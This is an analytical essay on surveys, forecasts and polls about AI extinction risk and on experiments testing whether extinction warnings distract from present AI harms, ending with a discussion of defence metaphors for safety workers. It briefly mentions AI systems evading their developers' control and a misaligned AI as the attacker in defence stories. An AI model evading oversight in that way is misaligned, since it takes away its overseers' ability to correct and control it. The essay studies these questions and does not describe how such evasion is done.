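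These people are answering different questions. Kokotajlo's figure is the probability that everyone dies, Christiano's "doom" is vaguer and assumes that human-level AI already exists, and Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent covers only ten years. The numbers can also be misunderstood. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), people inside a laboratory may use a 10 percent p(doom) as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, while people outside hear a safety alarm, as if an aircraft maker had given those odds for its next plane. Reporters also have more reason to quote a striking number than a dull one. A survey avoids some of these problems by asking many researchers the same question, most of whom would never volunteer a figure.

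### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who have published in leading AI conferences and journals four times since 2016. The newest results, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out in September 2026, but the researchers answered in 2024. Alexander reports that more than half of them gave at least a 10 percent chance that AI will lead to human extinction or to a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, and 72 percent wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority.

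These answers predate the events of 2026, including the attack on Hugging Face. Alexander thinks the numbers would probably be higher now, which is plausible but is a guess about how researchers reacted.

Grace describes the 2023 survey's method in AI Impacts' *FAQ* and says the other surveys were very similar. Her team wrote individually to about 20,000 people, every author it could reach from six publication venues, and 15 percent responded. The invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. The team paid respondents, typically $50, and sent many reminders. In 2024 it contacted tens of thousands of researchers and received 1,580 answers, which would put the response rate below 8 percent, about half the 2023 rate.

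In 2023, each respondent answered one of three randomly assigned versions of the extinction question and a separate question about how good or bad the long-run outcome would be. The median answers barely changed between 2016 and 2023.

| What the question asked about | 2016 (352 people) | 2022 (738) | 2023 (2,778) |
|---|---|---|---|
| An "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction | 5% | 5% | 5% |
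| AI advances causing extinction or similar disempowerment | Not asked | 5% | 5% |
| Human inability to control AI causing extinction or similar disempowerment | Not asked | 10% | 10% |
| AI advances causing extinction or similar disempowerment within 100 years | Not asked | Not asked | 5% |

Respondents disagreed widely, which the medians don't show. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a 2023 mean of 16.2 percent for the second question in the table. That is more than three times the median, because a minority of respondents gave very high figures.

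The median answer to the question about losing control of AI was twice as high as the median for extinction from AI by any route. This is odd because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so it cannot be the more likely of the two. Different people answered each version, so no individual was inconsistent, but mentioning a cause seems to have made the outcome easier to imagine. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) also found that the share of researchers who gave at least 10 percent in 2023 ranged from 38 to 51 percent, depending on the wording. Because one wording had already passed half that year, "more than half" in 2024 does not show that researchers had become more worried.

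The format of the answer may matter even more. Grace cites an experiment in which people first read examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way. Grace replies that researchers have seen this effect only once, and that someone who believed the chance was one in a million would round it to 0 or 1 percent, not to 5. She is probably right about the rounding, but if these changes can shift an estimate that much, many people had no settled probability in mind before they were asked.

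The surveys also don't show how many researchers fear literal extinction, because the question combines extinction with disempowerment, which people might survive. Grace concedes that extinction itself may account for only a small part of respondents' estimates, since some of them wrote about other outcomes. A headline that reports the answer as a "risk of extinction" is therefore misleading.

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and regretted it. In *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he told Scientific American that the survey encouraged baseless speculation without specifying how extinction would happen, and that such notions serve as a smokescreen for more urgent problems. Grace answered that at least one survey should ask whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern. The failure to specify how extinction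 would happen is a good reason not to treat the answers as forecasts. It is a weaker reason not to ask, because the surveys refuted the frequent claim that nobody who worked in AI was worried.

Many optimists about AI also worry about catastrophe. In 2023, 68 percent of respondents thought AI that surpassed humans was more likely to have good outcomes than bad ones, but 48 percent of these optimists gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 percent chance. Support for safety research has grown. In 2016, 47 percent wanted it to have higher priority, compared with 68 percent in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) and a similar 72 percent in 2024. However, the 2021 paper defined safety broadly enough to include making systems more robust and trustworthy, so a researcher who cared only about self-driving cars that fail to detect pedestrians could have agreed.

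In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. That is a stronger position than wanting more safety research, though a researcher could hold it out of concern about hacking or unemployment rather than existential risk.

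### The worry researchers name first

Only about 3 percent of AI researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry in a survey reported in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). Nature reported the figure in April 2026. In June and July 2024, the University College London team emailed 99,516 people who had published AI papers, and it analysed 4,260 completed surveys. The survey included the open-ended question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted the 3,718 answers into 51 categories, placing some answers in as many as three.

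| Greatest worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Privacy | 4.0% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% |
| Unspecified safety fears | 1.6% |
| Energy and resource use | 1.4% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |
| Fraud | 0.9% |

The most common worry reached only 10.6 percent, so the 3 percent for existential risk looks less like a dismissal. Existential risk came just behind bias and privacy and well ahead of fraud. Its share also depends on how the team categorized answers. One researcher feared the "eventual disempowerment of humans" as AI became more capable, which would be an existential catastrophe if it were permanent, but the team counted this answer under disempowerment. Adding alignment and control, advanced AI, unspecified safety fears and disempowerment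 to existential risk gives 12 percent. The true share is probably lower, because some answers may be in several of these categories and some concern milder problems. Even at 12 percent, about seven in eight researchers named something else.

In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, a plain-language account by a member of the survey team, Karanam answers the title question with "Our survey suggests not". That goes beyond the evidence, because respondents could name only their greatest worry. Someone who feared extinction but feared criminals more would count only under malicious use.

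The findings of AI Impacts and O'Donovan's team can both be true because they asked different questions. AI Impacts asked how likely a catastrophe was, and O'Donovan and colleagues asked what worried people most. A researcher might see a 10 percent chance that people will someday lose control of AI, be almost certain that swindlers will use it next year, and worry mostly about the swindlers. Still, the results are in some tension, because by the arithmetic that Jones applies to spending, a 10 percent chance of extinction would outweigh nearly every other worry. Many researchers who give such a figure may therefore have little confidence in it, or think about it much less than they think about problems they can already see.

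Beliefs about the technology explain some of the difference between researchers. In O'Donovan's survey, 51 percent agreed that artificial general intelligence was inevitable and 24 percent disagreed. About 5 percent of those who thought it inevitable named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1 percent of those who did not. Hype was named by 10 percent of the sceptics and 2 percent of those who thought it inevitable. As in the AI Impacts survey, most respondents were positive about AI overall, and only 9 percent thought its risks outweighed its benefits.

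### Who answers

Each team criticizes the other's methods. O'Donovan and colleagues object that AI Impacts treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and that asking for probabilities conceals how uncertain and varied their views are. Grace says that her survey had a response rate of 15 percent and theirs only 4. But her 15 percent includes everyone who entered any answer, while the 4 percent includes only people whose completed answers were analysed. O'Donovan's team at University College London reports 7.6 percent, based on everyone who started. That figure is fairer to compare with Grace's 15 percent, and it is still lower. In both surveys, the great majority of the researchers invited did not respond.

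Low response rates matter only if the people who answer think differently from those who don't. Grace checked for this in several ways. People with a particular interest in the social effects of superhuman machines were about a tenth of her 2023 respondents, too few to determine the median. Respondents who had given the subject little or very little thought also had a median of 5 percent. Women and people who had studied in Asia were both less likely to take part, but women expected less extreme outcomes, while people who had studied in Asia gave higher estimates of the risk.

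These checks make it unlikely that safety enthusiasts produced the result, but they are less able to detect researchers who stay away because they consider such surveys harmful. In 2024 AI Impacts asked people who declined to take part for their reasons, and only twelve gave them. Two objected to the possible effects of such surveys, including attention to long-term risks at the expense of "systemic problems". Twelve responses are too few to show how common this distraction claim is, but surveys on AI risk may be missing some of the people who believe it.

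Self-selection can have a very large effect. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience answered a question adapted from the 2023 survey, and the median answer was between 40 and 60 percent, roughly ten times the researchers' figure. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the gap partly to who chose to attend and partly to other causes, such as changes to the wording and more than two years of progress in AI.

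Surveying more researchers would not make their answers independent, because they read the same papers and hear the same famous estimates. AI Impacts' first survey was the 16th most discussed paper in the world in 2017, and some later respondents had probably seen its 5 percent estimate. If people who had barely considered the subject give the same median as everyone else, as Grace found, the figure does not seem to rest on much expert knowledge. Training neural networks teaches people a lot about how AI systems fail, but little about how governments would respond to one that was out of control.

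### Forecasters and their record

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, ran a tournament for 169 people, with incentives for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. Participants included experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or climate change, and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events in the near future.

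According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 6 percent chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause, while the median superforecaster gave 1 percent. For extinction caused by AI, the median was 3 percent among AI experts and 0.38 percent among superforecasters. The two groups disagreed partly over how soon AI would become powerful. When the superforecasters assumed that artificial general intelligence or something equally transformative would arrive by 2070, their estimate of the extinction risk more than quadrupled.

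The superforecasters and the experts did about equally well overall on the 38 short-term tournament questions that had answers by the middle of 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Unlike most of the experts, the superforecasters had a track record, which had seemed a reason to trust them more. Both groups underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters more than the experts, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Language models scored far higher on tests of mathematics and general knowledge than people had expected.

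That counts against the superforecasters' low estimate, because it partly assumed slow progress, but it does not show that the experts' 3 percent was right. Someone who predicts test scores well can still misjudge whether a powerful system would turn against people, or whether people could stop it.

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers answers from April and May 2026. Panelists rated the effect they expected AI to have by 2040 on a scale where level 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity, and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. Among panelists who had also answered nine months earlier, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap between the groups roughly halved.

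The superforecasters now expect artificial general intelligence slightly sooner than the experts do. Both groups gave a median probability of 80 percent that it would arrive before 2100. If it does, the median superforecaster expects it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050. The panel may still be underestimating the pace. It forecast that by the end of 2026 the best model would succeed four times out of five at software tasks that take a human expert about three and a half hours. Before the survey closed, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos had already reached three hours and six minutes on this measure.

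Despite faster progress, about 58 percent of the experts and 70 percent of the superforecasters predicted that AI would have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. But in a survey from May and June, both groups thought AI would more likely than not drive a major harm event by 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). Humanity could recover from such an event, so this forecast is compatible with a very low estimated probability of extinction.

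The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, expects much faster change. In its November 2026 *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all the authors thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown.

Nobody has a track record of predicting human extinction, which can happen only once. If humanity reaches 2100, that will fit an estimate of 0.38 percent, 3 percent or Carlsmith's 5 percent almost equally well. Forecasters can still be tested on earlier events, such as how often AI systems evade their developers' control. In a later project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about the danger, with one side estimating it at 20 percent and the other at 0.12 percent. It asked them to find questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would most change their minds.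 Waiting for those answers takes longer than averaging estimates, but it may eventually show which side understands AI better.

### The public before and after September 2026

Well before the warnings of September 2026, many Americans feared that AI would destroy humanity. In October 2025, YouGov surveyed 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News. According to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), 53 percent thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 63 percent thought it at least somewhat likely that people would lose control of AI. Among respondents who had used chatbots, 85 percent found them at least somewhat helpful.

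Public First, a London polling company, asked 2,064 American adults a similar question for Politico between 13 and 15 September 2026. By then, Coxon's resignation on 8 September and Hubinger's estimate had been widely reported. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17 percent called it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20 percent called the risk significant and 26 percent moderate.

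The two polls cannot show what effect the warnings had, because different companies ran them using different wording and scales. Fear appears to have risen from 53 to 63 percent if the September figure includes people who called the risk "moderate", but a moderate risk is not the same as a likely event. If we count only the people who answered "significant" or "almost certain", the September figure is 37 percent, and fear seems to have fallen by 16 points. The polls do show that the fear was common before and after the warnings.

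In the September poll, 70 percent of Kamala Harris's voters and 60 percent of Donald Trump's saw at least a moderate risk. Overall, 48 percent said AI was already good enough and that companies should pause its development to reduce risks, while 31 percent wanted development to continue because of its benefits. About half thought that AI leaders who warned of human extinction believed what they said, and 26 percent thought the warnings were marketing.

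All these people were responding to a danger that the pollster had named. Someone who has never thought about extinction can call the risk moderate when asked and then not think about it again. In another survey, of 4,890 American adults in the summer of 2024, 60 percent said they worried about AI in their daily lives not at all or only a little, and 14 percent said a lot or nearly all the time. That survey was done two years earlier, so the proportions may have changed. But the difference between the results suggests that many people who agree AI could destroy humanity do not spend much time worrying about it.

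People raise different concerns when asked about everyday harms. When Britain's Office for National Statistics gave people a list of possible negative effects in 2023, their three most common choices were disinformation, the use of their data without consent and cybercrime, followed by worse customer service. O'Donovan and colleagues put the same question to AI researchers, who chose the same top three. However, 28 percent of British respondents thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, about three times the share of researchers.

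None of these percentages shows how people rank extinction against losing a job, being defrauded, harm to a child or a higher electricity bill. Someone may think extinction is likely and still want the government to deal with electricity bills first, because they arrive every month and politicians can do something about them. The 48 percent who favoured a pause "to reduce risks" may also have had different risks in mind. To find out whether the September warnings displaced other worries, a pollster would have needed to ask the same questions about extinction and these nearer harms before and after 8 September, preferably to the same people.

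## Experiments on what extinction messages do to people's concerns

Researchers test whether extinction warnings push other worries aside by randomly choosing who reads one. The largest such study, run in 2024, found little sign that reading about extinction made people less worried about AI's present harms. Later tests suggest that the warnings also do rather little to get people to act. Researchers do not appear to have published any such experiment on lawmakers or grantmakers.

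### A limited pool of worry

The psychologist Elke Weber's "finite pool of worry" hypothesis could explain why fear of extinction would reduce other concerns, as the distraction claim holds. She proposed that people can worry only so much, so when one fear grows, others shrink. She developed the idea in the 1990s to explain why concern about the environment rises and falls. *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier findings that the 2008 recession displaced concern about climate change, with some people coming to doubt that the problem was real or severe.

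A rival hypothesis, affect generalisation, holds that worry about one threat spreads to others. If so, someone who reads that AI may end humanity should care more about biased hiring software, rather than less, as they would if worry were limited. *Unveiling the global nexus*, a study of pandemic fear and climate change, compares the two hypotheses.

Covid-19 provided a severe test of both hypotheses. Evensen's team surveyed 1,858 people in the United Kingdom in April 2019 and again in June 2020, after three months of lockdown. Answers to three of the four questions about how serious climate change was did not change significantly. On the fourth, about its seriousness for "you and your family", the average fell by only 0.10 on a five-point scale. When the team asked which was the bigger threat to the future of the world, 55 percent chose climate change and 33 percent chose Covid.

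The team also counted posts on Twitter. The share of British posts with a location tag that contained the word "climate" fell by more than half, from 0.145 percent in the year before the pandemic to 0.064 percent between March and August 2020, even though people were about as worried about climate change as before. The same could happen with AI. A legislator might be as troubled as ever by biased software and still not raise it for six months.

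Everyone lived through Covid, so there was no unexposed group to compare, and school strikes and Australian wildfires may have raised concern about the climate while the pandemic lowered it. Evensen and colleagues also suggest that climate change had become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry over the previous decade. If so, a newer, less familiar concern, such as biased algorithms, might be easier to displace.

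Other research is mixed. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of young people's worries, cites studies in which worry about the climate fell during the pandemic and during armed conflicts. By contrast, *Risk Perception of the SARS-CoV-2 Pandemic* reports that people's emotional response to Covid was linked to their perception of climate change risks. That fits affect generalisation, but the same link would appear if some people worry more than others about everything.

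Unlike Covid and climate change, which are separate subjects, extinction and biased hiring software are both concerns about AI. A frightening article about one could easily make a reader more suspicious of AI in general, and so more worried about the other. The shared subject may have the opposite effect in institutions, because a newspaper with one AI reporter or a parliament with time for one AI bill has to choose between the two.

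### Three experiments with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the distraction claim directly. The two political scientists at the University of Zurich registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, none of whom took part in more than one. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

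In each experiment, one group read five headlines, with short opening texts, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about immediate risks, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the style consistent across groups. Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. Depending on the experiment, they rated whether AI was capable of causing each outcome, how likely it was within ten years, and how much it would matter if it happened.

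Participants in the third experiment considered AI more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, regardless of what they had read. They worried most about ethical problems, bias, misinformation and job losses. They rated the impact of existential and immediate risks about equally, which is strange if an existential risk means catastrophe for the whole species. Some may have doubted how bad the catastrophe would be. A scale that ends at ten also makes it hard to show that one outcome is thousands of times worse than another.

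The table shows the effect of the extinction headlines compared with reading nothing. The last column gives the P value, corrected for testing many hypotheses at once. A P value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Corrected P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
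| AI's capability to cause existential risks | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.005 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
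| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The extinction headlines led people to rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. In the first experiment, ratings for immediate risks also rose, as affect generalisation predicts. They should have fallen if people's capacity for worry were strictly limited. The rise was smaller and no longer reliable in the third experiment.

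Only one result looks like displacement. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate risks 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, with a corrected P value just above the usual significance threshold. The drop did not reappear when Hoes and Gilardi asked the question again with more people in the third experiment. The simple average of the two experiments is a fall of about 0.16 points. The third experiment alone makes a fall of more than about 0.2 points unlikely on any of its three ten-point ratings of immediate risk.

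The title's "do not distract" is a little stronger than the article's conclusion, which is that there is no consistent evidence of distraction. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she said only that discussing long-term risks does not automatically make people less alert to present ones. She is unlikely to have wanted to defend the people who issue the warnings, since she called their fear "sci-fi doom" when she announced the finding. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary that welcomed the finding, objects to that description.

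This is good evidence against displacement in individual readers, at least immediately after reading. It is much weaker evidence about institutions with limited money and time, because participants could rate every risk a ten. A member of a parliamentary committee could read the same five headlines, remain just as concerned about biased software, and still vote to spend the next hearing on extinction.

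The experiments also measured only the effect of one short reading. By 2024, even the control group had lived through a year of headlines about the Center for AI Safety's statement and the pause letter. If that coverage had already made people less concerned about present harms, it would have done so in all four groups, so comparing them would not reveal the effect. Immediate harms still ranked first in the baseline ratings after that year, which is somewhat reassuring, but their lead might have been larger without the coverage.

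Hoes and Gilardi also asked participants about the importance of other social problems, about supporting and signing a petition for responsible AI development, and, in the second experiment, about support for AI regulation. Their article covers only the ratings of capability, likelihood and impact, so it does not show whether the extinction headlines changed which laws participants wanted.

### How far one text can change an opinion

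Extinction messages can change people's views much more than five headlines did. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the median estimate of existential risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50 to 70 percent after a talk and discussion at Harvard. Afterwards, 96 percent of respondents agreed that the risk should be a global priority. The people who knew least about the subject beforehand changed their estimates most. But the analysis covered only 89 people from a self-selected audience, with no comparison group that heard a different talk.

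News items have smaller effects. *AI x-risk in the news*, a campaign group's comparison of media reports, found that the reports raised their audiences' average estimates of the chance of human extinction by about 4 to 11 percentage points. An article by Yudkowsky in Time had the largest effect. The study again compared the same people's answers before and after, and someone who has just read an alarming article can easily guess which way the researchers expect their answer to change.

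Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, looked at a wider range of opinions. They mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes what people think of it, and found little effect. They also gave 97 Americans a packet of articles about catastrophic risks, including a passage that compared the power of future AI to that of nuclear weapons. Readers came away with a worse view of AI's effect on society and less confidence that testing could make AI systems safe. The evidence on whether they had become more afraid of losing control of AI was inconclusive, which is surprising given what they had read.

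The data gave positive evidence that participants' views on whether AI would replace human workers changed little or not at all. So reading strongly catastrophic material neither displaced this more ordinary subject nor made it more prominent. This is a loose test of whether extinction messages crowd out other concerns, though, because Hou and colleagues mostly asked whether AI would match doctors and teachers and whether people would prefer it, not how worried they were about unemployment. Part of the change in views on safety testing may also come from the questions themselves, because the researchers used different ones before and after the reading, in the same order for everybody.

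Hou's team judged that the substance of a text matters more than its style, but another experiment suggests that the way a harm is presented can still make a difference. In *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read a story about harm from AI. Every story increased concern, but stories with an identifiable victim increased it significantly more than statistical ones, apparently because readers found them more vivid. This puts extinction at a disadvantage because it would kill everyone, whereas a harm that has already happened usually has a victim who can be named and photographed.

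### Being worried and being willing to act

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, studied which messages about AI would make people sign a petition or contact their representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In October 2025, 1,063 Americans answered 15 questions each. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the respondent picked the most and least compelling. Each person therefore saw a typical message three or four times, alongside different messages.

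Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by messages about children. Existential risk had the lowest average score and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups in the population. It did best among people aged 18 to 24, where it came fourth. The messages about children were the most consistent, with all three scoring well. One message, about a chatbot therapist that made its user doubt what was real, lowered the average for mental health.

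This method, called maximum difference scaling, forces people to choose, so it shows what they would put first better than separate ratings do. But the scores are relative, so some theme has to come last even if every message would persuade people to act, and the study had no control group to show whether any of them would. The results also rely on respondents' own predictions of what would persuade them. Each theme had three messages, so a few weakly worded ones could have lowered existential risk by a place or two in the ranking, but they probably don't explain the whole gap between it and jobs.

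Trippenbach and colleagues explain the result by saying that people respond to what is concrete and close to their own lives. Their ranking only partly fits this explanation, because weapons of mass destruction, which hardly any respondent can have experienced, ranked above mental health and inequality. The team thinks anxiety about world security may have contributed. This seems likely, but it means that a remote danger can compete with more immediate concerns when people already find it believable.

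The team has a stake in the answer. Two of the four, including Trippenbach, work for the Seismic Foundation, which looks for groups of people who might take action over AI. All four accept that AI could cause human extinction. They want campaigns on jobs and children to produce audits, safety testing and liability rules that would also protect against a catastrophe. They admit that such a campaign could achieve only something shallow, such as an age limit for chatbots.

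Under their plan, people who fear extinction would put money and effort into present harms, the opposite of what the distraction claim predicts. But campaigners who follow the test scores will talk about jobs and children, and may do no more than before about problems that test badly, as inequality did here.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends a similar order. In July and August 2026 the company ran dial-test focus groups, in which people turn a dial to show how they feel about what they hear. It found that a case for safety rules worked with both conservatives and liberals if it began with jobs, data centres, privacy and harm to children, then covered the attack on Hugging Face, and left future catastrophes until last. Focus groups like these can help identify promising arguments, but they do not test whether those arguments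 work.

A randomised trial in Britain had a similar result. In March 2026 the Social Change Lab, which studies social movements, had 3,467 adults read about different harms from AI and then measured their willingness to act. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post by a technology entrepreneur who wants AI safety campaigners to change their approach, gives the scores on the Lab's index as 100 for environmental harms, 58 for job losses, 38 for damage to relationships and 14 for human extinction, the lowest of all. More than a quarter of all participants later signed a real petition for AI regulation, but this overall figure does not show whether people who had read about extinction signed less often.

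The Lab also designed its research for campaigners. Its Manifund funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, promised evidence that AI safety advocates and funders could use immediately. That aim gives the Lab a reason to look for differences between messages, but no obvious reason to want extinction messages to perform worse than others.

People give extinction much more weight when the question is about AI itself. In *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, a poll by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the subject, extinction was among the top reasons people gave for not developing advanced AI, and 64 percent wanted an immediate pause until it was proven safe. People can, without contradiction, think extinction is the best reason to stop superintelligence and still be more likely to sign a petition about their job. Campaigns for a pause might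 therefore be right to use different messages from campaigns for general regulation.

### When fear leads to action

Health researchers have studied frightening messages, such as those in anti-smoking campaigns, for decades. Most theories in this field predict that frightened people will respond in one of two ways. Those who believe they can do something about the danger will try to reduce it, while those who feel helpless will try to reduce their fear instead, by avoiding the subject or deciding that the warning is exaggerated.

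Two reviews that pooled many such experiments broadly support this account. Kim Witte and Mike Allen (2000), in *A Meta-Analysis of Fear Appeals*, found that strong warnings changed behaviour most when they also convinced people that they could do something effective. Strong warnings without that assurance produced the most defensive reactions. Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, combined results from more than 27,000 people. On average, frightening messages had a modest positive effect (0.29 standard deviations) on attitudes, intentions and behaviour. The effect was larger when the message told people that the recommended action would work, and when they had to act only once. They found no circumstances in which fear backfired.

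That last finding counts against part of Trippenbach's argument. He and his colleagues suggest that reminders of death make people defensive, so many may be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with extinction. They concede they have no direct experimental evidence of this for AI. The readers of the news items and the audience at Harvard did not dismiss the danger either, since their estimates went up.

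A better explanation is that people have nothing useful to do about the threat. Smokers can stop smoking, and residents who oppose a data centre know which council meeting to attend, but somebody who has just learned that a superintelligence may kill everyone has no comparable step to take, and signing a petition seems inadequate. Hou's readers even lost confidence in safety testing, one of the main remedies proposed.

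A British trial on another subject shows that messages can change people's opinions without changing their behaviour. Ostarek, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Messaging strategies to inspire public support for the right to protest*, gave about 3,500 adults one of five arguments for protest rights or an unrelated text. All five arguments improved attitudes, and three made people more willing to act. Only the argument that protest works changed what people did, making them two percentage points more likely to click through to a real petition or a tool for contacting their MP. Participants who read that a basic right was under threat were no more willing to act than those who read the unrelated text.

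The same two points might not appear in a campaign about AI, but the trial suggests comparing an extinction warning alone with the same warning followed by an account of how public pressure once stopped a dangerous technology. If the second did much better, extinction's low scores would be partly due to how campaigners have presented it.

The poor results on action only partly weaken the distraction claim. If extinction warnings rarely get the public to act, they can hardly be drawing a mass movement away from the victims of biased software. But they could still change what a ministry or foundation does, because a few persuaded people there control a great deal of money and time.

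### An experiment with a fixed budget

A proper test of the distraction claim would require people who help make policy or funding decisions to choose between priorities. Researchers could recruit legislators, their advisers and grant officers, and randomly assign them to read an extinction warning, an article of the same length about AI's present harms, or a neutral text about AI. Each participant would then divide a fixed sum among preventing extinction, reducing present harms from AI, and other uses.

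The third option is essential. Because the total is fixed, the changes that a warning causes have to cancel out:

ΔE + ΔP + ΔO = 0

Here ΔE is the change in the share for extinction risk, ΔP the change for present harms from AI, and ΔO the change for other purposes. Suppose the warning raises the share for extinction risk from 10 to 20 percent. If the share for present harms falls from 30 to 22 percent and the share for other purposes falls from 60 to 58, then eight of the ten points came from present harms, and the distraction claim is largely right. If present harms stay at 30 percent and other purposes, such as roads or hospitals, lose all ten points, the claim is wrong. If the list had only the two AI options, any gain for one would be a loss for the other, and the experiment would show distraction whether or not it existed.

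Researchers can reach politicians for studies like this. For *Persuasion with Precision* (2026), the consultancy Teneo's study of arguments about AI, pollsters surveyed 102 British members of Parliament early that year. The study used a randomised design for its sample of 2,004 members of the public, but the politicians only answered a survey.

A hundred politicians would not be enough, however. If their answers varied with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, an experiment with 51 in each of two groups would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 11 points. Detecting a difference of 5 points, which would still be a lot of money in a national budget, would take about 250 in each group. The total of 500 is more than three-quarters of the House of Commons, so researchers would have to work across several parliaments or include local councillors and officials.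 They could also ask everyone to divide the money before and after reading, which reduces the number needed if answers are fairly stable.

Experiments should also vary the messenger. In four studies with about 55,000 people, researchers at Boston College and Princeton tested who persuades Americans to act in environmental, health and technology crises. According to Boston College's *Mobilizing action* (2026), scientists and ordinary citizens were more persuasive than leaders of government and industry. A legislator may likewise react differently to an extinction warning from an independent scientist than to one from the head of an AI company. Critics of the warnings object mainly to those from company heads.

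The best version of this experiment would use real money, because people give away hypothetical money easily. A foundation could have its grant officers read different briefings before dividing an actual fund, then repeat the briefings over several months to see whether the effect grew or faded. Allocating time would work just as well. A committee chair with twenty hours of hearings to divide could not satisfy every request, and researchers could later check the hearing record to see whether the chair kept to the plan under pressure from party leaders, lobbyists and the news.

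## Safety workers as defenders: what the metaphor does

Essays, speeches and news stories often describe people who work on AI safety as soldiers, guards, firefighters or humanity's last line of defence. These metaphors might influence which policies people support and which experts they trust. Experiments on metaphors for crime, cancer and climate change suggest that any such influence would be small and unreliable, but none of these experiments concerned AI safety workers. The more serious objections concern the authority people claim by presenting themselves as humanity's defenders, and what they then allow themselves to do.

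### The roles in a defence story

The linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson argued that metaphor is a way of thinking as well as speaking. In their theory, which *Cancer experience in metaphors* summarises, a conceptual metaphor lets people understand one subject (the target) in terms of another (the source). In "she is battling cancer", the target is illness and the source is war. The source highlights some features of the target and makes others less noticeable. Describing cancer as a battle emphasises the patient's courage, for example, but makes it easy to forget that the enemy consists of her own cells.

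A defence story needs an attacker, a defender, somebody to defend and a weapon. It often also has bystanders who could help but haven't noticed the danger. In the AI version, the attacker is usually a misaligned system, and safety researchers defend humanity against it with research or a better-behaved AI. The bystanders are the public and legislators.

The attacker is the role in the defence metaphor that fits AI worst. An invading army comes from elsewhere, but a misaligned AI would come from a company, quite possibly the one that employs the defenders, and a defence story has no natural role for the company that built the threat. Gebru and her colleagues made a similar complaint in 2023, when they held the builders of AI systems responsible rather than the systems themselves.

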